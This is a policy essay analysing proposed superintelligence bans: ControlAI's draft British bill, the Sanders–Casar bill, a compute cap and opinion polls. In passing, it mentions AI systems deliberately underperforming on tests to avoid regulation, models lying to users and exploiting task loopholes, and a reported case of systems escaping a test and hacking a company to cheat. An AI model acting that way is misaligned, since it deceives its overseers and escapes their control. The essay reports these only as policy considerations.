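A halt to superintelligence research would stop work towards such a system, and might also stop some of the work on making one safe. A pause on the most advanced models would stop the leading companies from training their next general-purpose models, whatever their intended use. A prohibition on superintelligence alone would stop nothing today unless the law also covered the steps towards it. Targeted regulation need not halt anything, since a company could comply and carry on. One reader commenting on the article thought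 Lord Hunt wanted a moratorium on "all future AI features", which goes further than anything he wrote.

A ban on superintelligence has to define something nobody has yet seen. People have drawn the line in four places: performance compared with humans, the power to defeat the state, the steps that lead to superintelligence, and the amount of computation used to train a model.

An invented case helps to compare them. A London laboratory has a good general-purpose model and wants a better one. It has AI agents propose and run experiments on training methods and select the ones that work, then builds the results into its next model. Human staff read a weekly summary. The company describes its product as a programming assistant and never mentions superintelligence.

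### Performance against humans

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This description is in the introductory text, but the demand that people signed does not define the term.

Lord Tarassenko preferred a definition from a Google DeepMind paper, which he summarised in the January debate (Hansard). The paper ranks AI on five levels, from "emerging" (level 1), which matches an unskilled human, to "superhuman" (level 5), which outperforms everyone. It also separates narrow AI, built for one application, from general AI. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, is already superhuman in its narrow field. He said general AI was still at level 1, and that level 2 was much closer than level 5.

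Lord Hunt wants beneficial applications of AI to flourish, and the distinction between narrow and general AI is useful for that. A government could ban general systems at level 5 and still allow AlphaFold, which is narrow.

A developer has to build a system before anyone can measure it against humans, which is too late if the fear is that people could not control a superintelligent system. "Essentially all" is also a demanding threshold. A dangerous system that was brilliant at mathematics but poor at ordinary freelance work would remain lawful, as would a system that deliberately underperformed in tests.

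A lower threshold brings a different problem, which is vagueness. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on 3 September 2026. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, they say the ban would cover AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. They do not say which humans or how many tasks, so a strict regulator could decide that today's frontier models already qualify, and a lenient one could decide that nothing does. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI Superintelligence* reasonably called superintelligence a "nebulous term".

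The London laboratory could continue its work under the Superintelligence Statement's definition. If an investigator asked whether it was trying to develop superintelligence, it would answer that it was building a programming assistant. A rival that ran the same experiments but advertised a more ambitious goal would face greater legal risk.

### Power to defeat the state

ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the House of Commons, defines a superintelligent system by what it could do to the authorities rather than by comparison with humans. Under clause 3, the system must be able to cause serious damage to British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Clause 3 provides nearly all the limits on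 the ban's scope, because clause 2 defines an AI system broadly as anything that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify.

This definition has advantages. It is based on the harm people fear, so a program that only proved theorems would be lawful however capable it was. It also depends on what a system can do rather than what it tends to do, so a developer could not avoid the moratorium by promising that the system was obedient.

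But the definition also covers some things that are not superintelligence. A specialised hacking program that shut down the electricity grid and evaded the intelligence services might qualify, since it would need to "circumvent" only one of the authorities. The definition fits less well when officials gradually hand over their decisions to AI, although a court might stretch "displace" to cover that.

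Nobody can safely test a model against the armed forces, either. An inspector would have to infer the model's abilities from simplified tasks like AISI's, which are an uncertain guide to what it could do in the real world.

Supporters of the bill do not always describe superintelligence in the same way. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, another of Sobel's proposals, requires it to be able to compromise national security autonomously, escape oversight and destabilise international affairs. A system that could cripple Britain without disturbing the rest of the world would meet the bill's definition but not the amendment's. When he introduced the bill, Sobel spoke of an entity "capable of improving itself, replicating itself and resisting attempts to shut it down", as Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports, but Clause 3 requires none of those abilities. Sanders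 and Casar combine both approaches in their bill, which also covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the American government.

The London laboratory's next model would probably fall outside clause 3. It may be better at hacking than the last, but nothing suggests that it could defeat the police or the army. The laboratory could still be prosecuted, because ControlAI's draft also makes it an offence to recklessly risk building a superintelligent system. The draft presumes a substantial risk wherever someone's work has materially improved one of several listed skills, including hacking. A prosecutor would then only have to show that the laboratory had failed to consider the risk properly, or had gone ahead when a reasonable developer would not.

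### Precursor skills and automated research

ControlAI's list of skills is part of an attempt to cover earlier stages of development. Clauses 4 to 6 of its draft define three kinds of precursor: resources, skills and "accelerants", which are research objectives that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or more feasible. The Home Secretary would have to list compute as a resource and could add others. Suppliers of a listed resource would have to keep records of who used it.

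Clause 5 names four skills:

- breaking into computer systems;
- manipulating people into acts that seriously harm themselves, others or the public;
- obtaining enough money or credit to acquire staff, services or infrastructure;
- designing or procuring dangerous technology, such as biological weapons or armed robots.

A skill counts only if the system can exercise it "independently". It acts independently if human involvement is "nominal or perfunctory", if people merely supply resources or access at its direction, or if they otherwise lack meaningful control over the steps that matter. A hacking tool that a person directs throughout is therefore not a precursor, even if it causes great damage.

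Evaluators can test for skills like these now, long before anyone builds a superintelligence, but general improvements to a model tend to raise them too. A model that writes better software will usually be better at finding flaws in other people's, and one that negotiates well has some of the skills needed to manipulate people. To address this, ControlAI's draft would require developers to manage other abilities that could produce "transferable gains" in the listed skills. They would have to take precautions against any "material" improvement, meaning one that a qualified evaluator would consider meaningful.

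Read strictly, that comes close to the pause on frontier models that Lord Hunt's subtitle suggests, though his text does not call for one. ControlAI can point to a requirement, meant as a safeguard, that ministers explain to Parliament why any rules about precautions restrict no more than the danger requires before they make them. How much work stopped would depend heavily on how ministers used their power to make these rules.

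Clause 6 is more definite, and it is the most direct threat to the London laboratory. It requires the Home Secretary to list automated AI research as an accelerant, which makes pursuing it an offence. The definition takes in choosing hypotheses and designs, building and testing AI systems, producing training data, changing the feedback that a model learns from, running research from end to end and designing AI chips. The ban applies to the objective of enabling AI systems to do such work to a substantial extent and with "material autonomy". A system has material autonomy if it meets two conditions:

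1. It determines or materially influences the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research.
2. No human has specified or approved those objectives, agenda, designs or methods in advance of each material stage.

The laboratory's agents clearly meet the first condition, because whoever proposes the experiments influences the agenda. Whether they meet the second depends on what the staff do on Mondays. If the staff only read about the previous week's work, nobody has approved anything in advance and the laboratory is probably breaking the law. If they approve a plan for the coming week, the laboratory can argue that its agents lack material autonomy, even though the agents do the same work. A prosecutor might reply that the agents pass through many material stages between Mondays, but the draft does not define a stage.

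Clause 6 also does not require anyone to understand what they approve. The words that discount "nominal or perfunctory" involvement apply only to clause 5. A laboratory might therefore stay within the law even if a researcher approved plans with little scrutiny, unless a court interpreted approval more strictly. ControlAI could fix this by adding the same words to clause 6.

Two numbering errors also need correcting. The test for material autonomy refers to its own subsection instead of the one that contains the ban. Ministers may add accelerants to the list, but the requirement that both Houses approve such additions is attached to the wrong subsection, so on a literal reading a minister could ban a new field of research without a vote.

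A bigger difficulty for Lord Hunt than these drafting faults is how much clause 6 would stop at once. AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. A company could keep some of this work automated by having people approve each stage, but it would lose much of the speed that made automation attractive.

Supporters of a ban may see that as its purpose. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research and, within months or a few years, produce AI far beyond human ability. If superintelligence is likely to come that way, a ban that exempted automated research would miss the most important step. But including it makes it harder to promise, as Lord Hunt does, that Britain need not sacrifice growth.

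### A cap on training compute

Scher and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States propose limits that a developer could check before starting work. The limits are based on the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps, in a training run. Their agreement would prohibit any run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither.

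The cap is low enough to stop anyone from training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, though people could keep using existing ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B. They chose a cautious figure for the cap because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous.

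A numerical cap on compute is much easier to apply than a judgement about whether a system could defeat the army. But compute is only an indirect measure of a model's ability, because researchers keep finding more efficient methods. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a developer could train a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1 within the cap after about fifteen months. After four years, a training run at the cap would produce a model as capable as one that takes 81 times as much compute today.

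Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and his colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven. They also worry that entirely different kinds of AI might need far less compute. Some recent models gain ability by doing more computation when they answer a question, which a limit on training does not cover.

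Under a cap alone, the London laboratory's agents could continue their small experiments without permission, as long as each used less than 10²² FLOP. The final training run might exceed 10²⁴ FLOP and be illegal. The laboratory would then have a strong incentive to use its agents to find a more efficient method, which would bring the next model back under the cap.

The proposed agreement also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence. Its designers admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that limiting compute alone would only delay superintelligence. They would exempt safe AI for particular uses, such as self-driving cars. ControlAI, by contrast, would have suppliers report on compute but sets no numerical cap.

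For a moratorium to work, a government would probably need both a cap and something like clause 6. The definitions closest to Lord Hunt's article would let the London laboratory continue, and the ones that would stop it would also stop things the leading companies do every day.

### When scientists would have to agree

The Superintelligence Statement calls for a prohibition "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in. These are minimum conditions, so a government could keep the ban after both are met.

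Lord Hunt changes the first condition slightly. He writes of a consensus that superintelligence "can" be developed safely and controllably, whereas the Future of Life Institute uses "will". Scientists might agree that a careful developer could build a safe system but doubt that the actual developers would be careful. Work could then resume under his version but not under the institute's.

Neither version gives a standard of safety, and signatories differ on what it should be. Yoshua Bengio wants systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", as Hardin quotes him. A commentary in favour of the ban, *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, requires only that the risk of everyone dying, or of humanity losing control over its future, be "very low", though not zero. A safety method might meet this lower standard but still fall far short of Bengio's.

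Someone would also have to decide which scientists count towards a consensus and how much dissent it allows. A survey of researchers would be one measure, but existing surveys cover how likely disaster is, not whether a particular method would prevent it. The International AI Safety Report could assess the evidence, though it makes no recommendations.

In the January debate, Lord Tarassenko supported Baroness Harding's proposal for a commission on the ethics of general superintelligence and suggested that it consult experts such as Hinton, LeCun, Amodei and Demis Hassabis. He thought that nobody could enforce a moratorium, and he did not propose that the commission decide when to end one. But his list shows how hard that decision would be, because two of the four experts run companies that want to build advanced AI, and the other two disagree about whether it is dangerous.

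Scher and colleagues offer conditions that are easier to examine. They suggest that safety researchers should first have a record of several years of solving problems in making AI systems do what people intend. The other conditions are strong controls on misuse, a single development project under global monitoring, and an established consensus that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence. Governments might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues expect that all this could take decades.

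The bans in the two bills would be harder to lift than Lord Hunt's moratorium. ControlAI's draft contains no conditions for ending its ban and no procedure for reviewing it, so the ban would last until Parliament repealed it. The American ban would be permanent, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Sanders and Casar's separate pause on advanced AI would last until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. That condition is easy to check, but officials could meet it without anyone proving that superintelligence is safe.

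### Whether a ban would block the evidence

If nobody may do the research, scientists seem unlikely ever to reach the consensus that would end the ban. Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, a Labour peer, objected more broadly in January that inquiry and discovery were "deeply ingrained in the human psyche". He asked the minister to confirm that the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence.

ControlAI's draft partly supports this objection. A developer could not argue in its defence that the banned work was an adjunct to research for other purposes. In deciding whether someone had been reckless, a court would have to consider only precautions meant to prevent a superintelligent system and disregard those meant to manage its risks, so learning how to control such a system would not count in a laboratory's favour. Clause 6 also covers evaluation methods, so the London laboratory could not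 let its agents run safety research unsupervised either.

Supporters reply that researchers do not need a more powerful and dangerous model to study while they cannot solve the problems in current ones. Scher and his colleagues point out that users can still trick these models into producing what developers have tried to prevent. Models also exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users. Under both the proposed agreement and ControlAI's draft, researchers could continue to study existing models.

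Some people in the industry think a short pause would be enough, because AI systems could soon do the safety research themselves. Scher and his colleagues consider that a gamble. Early human-level systems might be unable to solve the problem, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. People would also have to trust the systems that did the research, or find a way to get useful work from systems they did not trust.

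The reply is convincing about the early years of a moratorium but less so about its end. Scher and his colleagues themselves expect the hardest safety problems to appear only in very advanced systems, when humanity could not recover from failure. If they are right, success with today's models cannot show that a method would work on superintelligence, and a cautious scientist might never join the consensus. Their monitored global project suggests a solution, in which a few researchers would build slightly stronger systems under supervision and stop if the methods failed. ControlAI's draft has no licence for such work, so its ban could prevent the research needed to justify lifting it.

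### What the polls can measure

Opinion polls are the obvious way to measure public buy-in, and most polls about superintelligence come from groups that want to stop it. YouGov polled British adults for ControlAI on 18 and 19 October 2023, and 60% supported an international treaty to ban "smarter-than-human" AI (ControlAI, *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation*, 2023).

YouGov questioned 2,344 adults online for the same group on 16 and 17 January 2025 and weighted the answers to represent the country. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) lists the results but not the full questions, and Perrigo (2025) reported the poll for TIME in *Brits Want to Ban ‘Smarter Than Human’ AI*. Again 60% would prohibit AI that could become smarter than humans, while 63% would prohibit AI that could repeatedly improve itself and 75% would prohibit AI that could break out of its environment.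 People seem to object more to AI that could escape than to AI that could outsmart them, which favours a definition like clause 3 over one based on human performance.

Polls from other sources point in a similar direction. The Center for Data Innovation (2024) found that 21% of British adults thought it was a good idea to try to create superintelligence, and that 40% had not known that leading laboratories were trying. According to Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report*, a YouGov survey of 2,911 adults in December 2025 found that 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, though this does not necessarily mean they wanted a halt.

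The American poll behind the Future of Life Institute's figures is the most detailed. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 2,000 adults answered between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. They first read a description of "Superhuman AI" as exceeding the best humans "across virtually all cognitive tasks". They were also told that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, that proponents expected enormous benefits and that critics warned of extreme risks. They then rated reasons for building it and reasons against, including human extinction.

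The well-known 64% combines two groups. About 30% said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, which leaves about 34% who would allow it once developers had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. Only the second group shares the position of the Superintelligence Statement. The press release gave the 64% without the split, while Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* put the 30% beneath its headline. The split matters for lifting a ban because no proof of safety would satisfy the first group.

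The 5% who supposedly support the status quo are only those who wanted development "as quickly as possible" in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Others chose development through normal business processes, which is arguably a better description of the status quo. Together, the two groups made up 16% of respondents on superhuman AI.

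Respondents could also support conflicting policies. When the pollsters asked about approaches to advanced AI, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers had proved it safe, so at least 37% must have supported both. A minister could cite those people as supporters of either Lord Hunt's moratorium or ordinary regulation.

Bryson Gillette found that people who knew more about AI were more likely to oppose superhuman AI. In the best-informed group, 72% would forbid it or delay it until it is proven safe, compared with 49% of the least informed. However, the pollsters' test of knowledge gave people marks for knowing that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down, so it will tend to place worried people among the well informed.

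Wording also affects poll answers. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults, partly to repeat an earlier YouGov poll on pausing some AI research. Support was slightly lower than in the YouGov poll, perhaps because the new questions were more neutral. In the same Rethink Priorities poll, 72% said they worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life. By September 2026, 68% of American voters supported the Sanders and Casar bill, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). The 2023 finding still suggests that people may support a measure when a pollster describes it but seldom think about it otherwise.

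These polls are reasonable evidence that a government could impose a moratorium without defying public opinion. They are little help in predicting how long support would last if a ban delayed a medical treatment or put people out of work. They are even less useful for deciding when to lift a moratorium, because they don't show what would persuade its supporters to let work resume. It is also unclear whose consent would count, because a British government could poll its own citizens, but Lord Hunt wants a moratorium that binds other countries too.

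## Writing the ban into British law

Lord Hunt's article contains no legal text. The closest thing to a law enacting his moratorium is ControlAI's draft Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which has 42 clauses. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped write the bill. Alex Sobel took up the proposal in the Commons in September 2026. Under the bill, the Home Secretary would run the whole scheme but could delegate enforcement to another public body.

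### The offences

Clause 7 of ControlAI's draft, which contains the main offence, would make it a crime to work intentionally on developing a superintelligent system, or on anything designed to "facilitate" its development. It would also be a crime to carry on any activity with reckless disregard for the risk of doing either. Someone charged with the intentional offence could not argue in defence that the work was meant to do good, or that it followed a voluntary code, such as the safety policies AI companies write for themselves.

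Few companies would admit to building superintelligence in a country that had banned it, so most prosecutions would probably depend on proving recklessness. The Home Secretary's rules under clause 13 would have to require developers to filter out training data likely to improve the listed precursor skills, such as hacking, and to avoid rewarding a model for those skills during training. Under clause 8, a breach of these rules connected with the risk of superintelligence would be enough to prove recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary. A laboratory that skipped a data filter could therefore face the most serious charge in the draft as well as a penalty for breaking the rules.

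Clause 14 makes it a separate offence to intentionally pursue automated AI research. A prosecutor would not have to show that the accused wanted superintelligence or was close to building it. The ban would not take effect until the Home Secretary made the necessary regulations, and the draft sets no deadline for them.

The maximum sentence for an individual is life imprisonment. If a company commits an offence, clause 22 would treat anyone who took part in activities that contributed to it as having committed it too, so a junior engineer could be tried as well as the chief executive. The clause's defence would require the engineer to show that they did not intend to take part in such work, could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. A judge would have to consider the engineer's seniority and control over the work, but only at sentencing.

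### Records, inspections and orders to stop

Under clause 12, the Home Secretary could designate companies that supply or control computing power for AI, starting with the largest. Each would keep a register of its customers, how much compute they used and, as far as the supplier knew, what for. It would also send the Home Office regular returns on its total capacity and its biggest customers. Every supplier, designated or not, would have to report a customer it suspected of breaking the law, much as banks report suspected money laundering. These records would show who has enough compute to train a large model. They would reveal less about the model's purpose, because a supplier usually knows only what the customer has told it, and the London laboratory would presumably describe its model as a programming assistant.

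Clause 25 would let inspectors visit a business that has duties under the Act without any suspicion, and visit others on reasonable suspicion of the main offences. They could enter any premises except homes, copy records, and test the company's AI systems. They could also forbid the company to watch the tests or keep records of them. This is a sensible precaution, because a developer that knew the test questions could train its next model to pass.

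If an inspector found something alarming, the Home Secretary could order the company to stop in one of two ways. A suspension notice, under clause 26, requires a reasonable belief that the company has broken the law or is likely to, and that continuing would create a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. An emergency direction, under clause 29, can be issued even to a company that has obeyed every rule, but it requires a reasonable belief that one of the company's systems has reached, or is approaching, a level of precursor skill that endangers national security.

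The draft limits emergency directions more tightly than suspension notices. An emergency direction lasts six months at most, and to renew it the Home Secretary must review the evidence and give Parliament reasons. The Home Secretary must also consider whether a milder measure would do. A suspension notice has no maximum length, and the draft doesn't require anyone to report to Parliament or consider milder measures. Neither power needs a court's approval, and the draft provides no appeal against either, so a company would have to rely on judicial review. A minister could avoid the limits on emergency directions by issuing a suspension notice instead whenever a breach seemed likely.

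Threats of prison may also discourage people from reporting accidents. Suppose a laboratory discovers after training a model that it has become much better at hacking. The government would want to know at once, but the laboratory would have good reason to keep quiet. ControlAI addresses this in clause 23, which requires the Home Secretary to set up a self-reporting scheme for people who took the prescribed measures and had an accident anyway. Clause 24 adds anonymous channels for whistleblowers, immunity for those who act in good faith and try to prevent breaches, and criminal penalties for retaliation.

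The timing undermines this. The Act would come into force three months after Royal Assent, but the Home Secretary would have six months to create both schemes. For up to three months, people could face prosecution for the intentional offence without the protection meant to encourage them to come forward. The immunity for whistleblowers also covers only prosecution "under this Part", meaning Part 4, on enforcement, whereas the main offence is in Part 2. A lawyer could argue that the immunity still applies because an employee's liability arises through clause 22, which is in Part 4, but a whistleblower facing a possible life sentence would want clearer protection.

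### What a company could lose

Clause 17 sets the maximum fine for a company at £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover in the previous business year, whichever is greater. If the offence continues, a court can add a daily fine of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover.

For a company with a turnover of £300 billion, a 10% fine is £30 billion. Its average daily turnover is about £822 million, so a daily fine of 5% is about £41 million. Daily fines would total £15 billion a year and take two years to equal the original fine.

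| Turnover of the convicted company | Maximum fine | Maximum daily fine |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | £18 million | Nothing |
| £1 billion | £100 million | About £137,000 |
| £300 billion | £30 billion | About £41 million |

A start-up that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing would face a fine of only £18 million and no daily fine, which it might regard as a cost of doing business. Even for the largest company, the daily fine would take only a twentieth of its revenue. But Clause 10 treats a continuing offence as a new offence each day, so a prosecutor might ask for up to 10% of annual turnover for every day. The drafters probably meant the daily fine to replace these repeated penalties, but they should say so.

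The maximum fine also depends on whose turnover the court counts. Suppose the London laboratory is a subsidiary with a turnover of £1 billion and its American parent has a turnover of £300 billion. ControlAI's draft bases the fine on the turnover of the "person" convicted, and its definition of a person covers companies but does not mention groups of companies. British law normally treats a subsidiary as a separate person from its parent, so on the natural reading the maximum is £100 million, not £30 billion. The group might lower it further if the laboratory sells only to its parent, because the two companies would set the prices that determine the laboratory's turnover.

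A prosecutor could try to reach the larger sum by charging the parent as well. Clause 38 treats a company as active in Britain if it "directs, controls or materially influences" the work done there, and a court could look at who approved the budget, allocated the compute and set the technical goals. For most large companies, that would be headquarters. But the prosecutor would have to prove that the parent had itself acted intentionally or recklessly, and then collect the money from a company based abroad. Defining turnover to include the whole group's revenue would be simpler. The Online Safety Act 2023, which uses the same figures of £18 million and 10%, already allows group revenue to be counted in some cases.

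After a conviction, the court would have to order the trained models, data, code and hardware involved to be forfeited and then destroyed, except for anything needed as evidence. For a start-up with few sales, this could be worse than the fine, because losing its models could mean losing the business. The draft has no exception for hardware that belongs to somebody else, so a cloud company could in theory lose chips that a convicted customer had rented.

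### Who else the draft might catch

ControlAI asks its supporters to demand a "surgical" AI bill, but the word "facilitate" in clause 7 is hard to reconcile with that. The clause gives two examples, deliberately improving a precursor skill and pursuing automated AI research, and leaves the list open. The offence is wider still because it covers recklessness, which requires only a substantial risk that someone's work "could" facilitate superintelligence. A university group that publishes a more efficient way to train models helps every laboratory that reads the paper. The group could argue that any reasonable researcher would have published, and a jury might well agree, but some academics would still rather change subject than risk prosecution.

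Security companies would have a more immediate problem. Many of them attack their clients' computers, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. An AI system that can do this by itself has the skill ControlAI describes as independently gaining "unauthorised access", since breaking in takes the same ability whether or not the owner has agreed. Clause 7 lists deliberately improving that skill as an example of facilitating superintelligence. Supervising the system would not necessarily help, because the draft's test is whether it is capable of working with only nominal human involvement, even if no one lets it. The company would have to build a tool that depended on a human operator, while attackers abroad used autonomous ones.

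The government's own testers might be in the same position. The main offences bind the Crown, and the draft has no exemption for AISI. If AISI staff trained a model to bring out its full hacking ability, they would be deliberately improving a precursor skill. Clause 9 also forbids anyone to operate a superintelligent system, while clause 25 allows inspectors to operate the systems they examine. A court would probably not convict the inspectors, but an express exemption would be safer.

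The effect on medicine is less direct. Knowledge of viruses and toxins can help people make vaccines as well as weapons, so models would become less useful to medical researchers if the Home Secretary required developers to filter out too much of it. The ban on automated research could also cover a hospital whose AI agents improve a program for detecting tumours, because the draft sets no minimum size for an AI system. The hospital could reasonably argue that its work does not meet the draft's test for an accelerant, but it would be better if it did not have to argue this in a criminal court.

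The draft has some protection against excessive rules. At least every six months, the Home Secretary would have to review the statement that justifies the precautions to Parliament. The burden on each developer must also be proportionate to the risk that its work will improve a precursor skill. These are serious limits on the regulations, but they do not restrict clause 7, which Parliament would enact directly.

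Wrong cross-references add to the uncertainty:

- Clause 20 sets the fine for ignoring the prescribed precautions, but it refers to clause 13(7), which is the Home Secretary's duty to review the assessment. The offence is in 13(9). Read literally, the draft has no penalty for it.
- Clause 18 gives the penalties for an offence under clause 14(1), but clause 14 has no subsections.
- Clause 25 allows inspections of businesses with duties under clause 12(9), which gives the Home Secretary a power and imposes no duty on any business. The drafters probably meant 12(10), the duty to report suspicions.
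- Clause 34 refers to clause 36 for the meaning of "reporting period", which is in clause 35.

Courts can correct an obvious mistake in a statute, though they are more cautious when someone may go to prison as a result. A parliamentary committee could correct all four mistakes in a few minutes. Narrowing "facilitate" would take much longer, because it could open the loopholes that the drafters were trying to close.

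### Leaving Britain

Under clause 38, work carried out wholly abroad is not an offence. Work counts as British if a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place in the United Kingdom. The ban would still cover the London laboratory if it rented servers in Iceland while its researchers stayed in London, but not if it moved the researchers too and kept only a sales office. Britain would then lose the jobs, the tax and its inspectors' right to enter and test the models, while the research continued as before.

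Sobel's bill might not cover the incident he used to promote it. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, he described how OpenAI's systems escaped from a test, reached the open internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal information that would help them cheat. If OpenAI ran that test entirely outside Britain, clause 38 would exclude it from the proposed law, even if the systems had attacked a British company.

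Supporters of the bill acknowledge that a domestic ban is not enough. ControlAI calls it a first step towards an international agreement, which the draft would oblige the Home Secretary to seek. Sobel wrote that it "may not, on its own, deliver an international agreement" but would force the government to face the threat. Out-Law reports that ControlAI is also working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, which would leave laboratories fewer countries to move to.

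The United States matters most here, since the leading Western companies are based there. Sanders and Casar's bill would be at least as harsh on companies as the British draft. *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, lists the penalty for a company that tries to evade the ban as the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company. If both bills became law, a laboratory could not avoid a ban by moving from London to San Francisco. But Out-Law thought the American bill was unlikely to get far against a Republican majority in Congress and a president who favours AI development. Until another major country passes such a law, a company determined to continue would most likely respond to a strict British ban by moving abroad.

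### Sobel's bill in Parliament

ControlAI published its draft on 7 September 2026, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Sobel introduced his bill the next day under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP up to ten minutes to argue for a new law and lets another MP reply briefly. He warned the Commons of "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". The government had already decided not to support him. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) quotes its view that a ban was not the "right approach".

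On 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back the bill and to pursue an international agreement during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. Stan (2026), in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*, reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers, the former head of the civil service Robin Butler, Labour's John McDonnell and the Conservative Zac Goldsmith. Baroness Foster, who had spoken in Lord Hunt's debate in January, also signed. Stan's partial list of signatories does not include Lord Hunt, but he may also have signed.

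The letter is better evidence of support for a ban than the 125 signatures on ControlAI's campaign statement, because the statement does not mention a ban. Several dozen parliamentarians signed the letter in support of a ban even after the government had rejected it. That is a respectable number for a new cause but a small fraction of the two Houses.

It is less certain that these parliamentarians were endorsing the 42 clauses. News reports treat ControlAI's draft and Sobel's bill as the same thing, and Stan quotes the bill as prohibiting "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems", which nearly matches the opening words of the draft. But Parliament lists the bill as the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, without the word "Security" that appears in the draft's title. An MP can introduce a bill of this kind with only a title and a one-sentence summary,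 and Parallel Parliament, a website that follows proceedings at Westminster, notes that the full text of such bills may never have been tabled. ControlAI's draft is therefore the best guide to what Sobel wants, but Parliament may not have it, and he could correct its faults before he publishes a text.

The next stage was the second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles, which Sobel had scheduled for Friday 13 November. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) listed his bill twelfth of 28. Five of the eleven bills ahead of it came from the Conservative MP for Christchurch, who had thirteen on the list. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a debate called by the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake for 19 November as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber, so MPs cannot have debated Sobel's bill on 13 November.

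Private members' bills far down the list almost never become law. Campbell (2016), in *frustrations of getting bills made into law*, described the system from experience as an MP. The Commons set aside 13 Fridays a year for these bills, and government backbenchers used that time to vote down bills they disliked or "talk them out" by speaking until time ran out. The MPs who do best in an annual ballot get the first places on the list. Other MPs have to hope their bills pass without debate at the end of the day, which a single MP can prevent by calling out "Object".

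Parallel Parliament's *Friday 11th July 2025* (2025) shows how quickly this happens. The clerk reaches a bill, somebody objects, and the bill moves to another Friday in September, when somebody can object again. One of the bills delayed this way was on the Bank of England's inflation targets. A bill with the same title was tenth on the list in November 2026, two places above Sobel's.

Campbell mentions one exception, the "handout" bill, which ministers give to a cooperative backbencher and then help through Parliament. Sobel could not expect that help for a bill the government opposed. UK Parliament's *Private Members' Bill (under the Ten Minute Rule)* says that MPs often use the procedure to voice an opinion rather than to seriously try to change the law. By that standard, Sobel did fairly well, since he got press coverage, a letter from more than 70 colleagues and a public answer from the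 government within a week.

A backbencher has a better chance of changing the law by amending a government bill, because ministers have to find time for those. Sobel had already tried this with his "kill switch" amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment would create an emergency power to shut down dangerous AI, much like clause 29. In PoliticsHome he urged the House of Lords to take it up in the autumn. As a peer, Lord Hunt could table or support such an amendment. But it would fall well short of his moratorium, because companies could keep trying to build superintelligence until a minister used the power.

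## Persuading companies and other states to stop

A British law would bind only companies that work in Britain. The rest of Lord Hunt's plan depends on people Parliament cannot command, chiefly the heads of a few American companies and the governments of the United States and China. He is largely right that the companies will not stop unless governments make them. No government wants to lose control of AI, but some may still think racing is worth the risk.

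### What the companies have offered

Lord Hunt and Baroness Foster both told the Lords what Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said at Davos a week earlier, but Hansard records different versions. Lord Hunt said Hassabis would advocate a pause "if other companies and countries followed suit", which might conceivably mean that Google DeepMind would go first. Baroness Foster said he would support a halt "if every other country and company agreed to do so", so a single refusal would release him from the offer.

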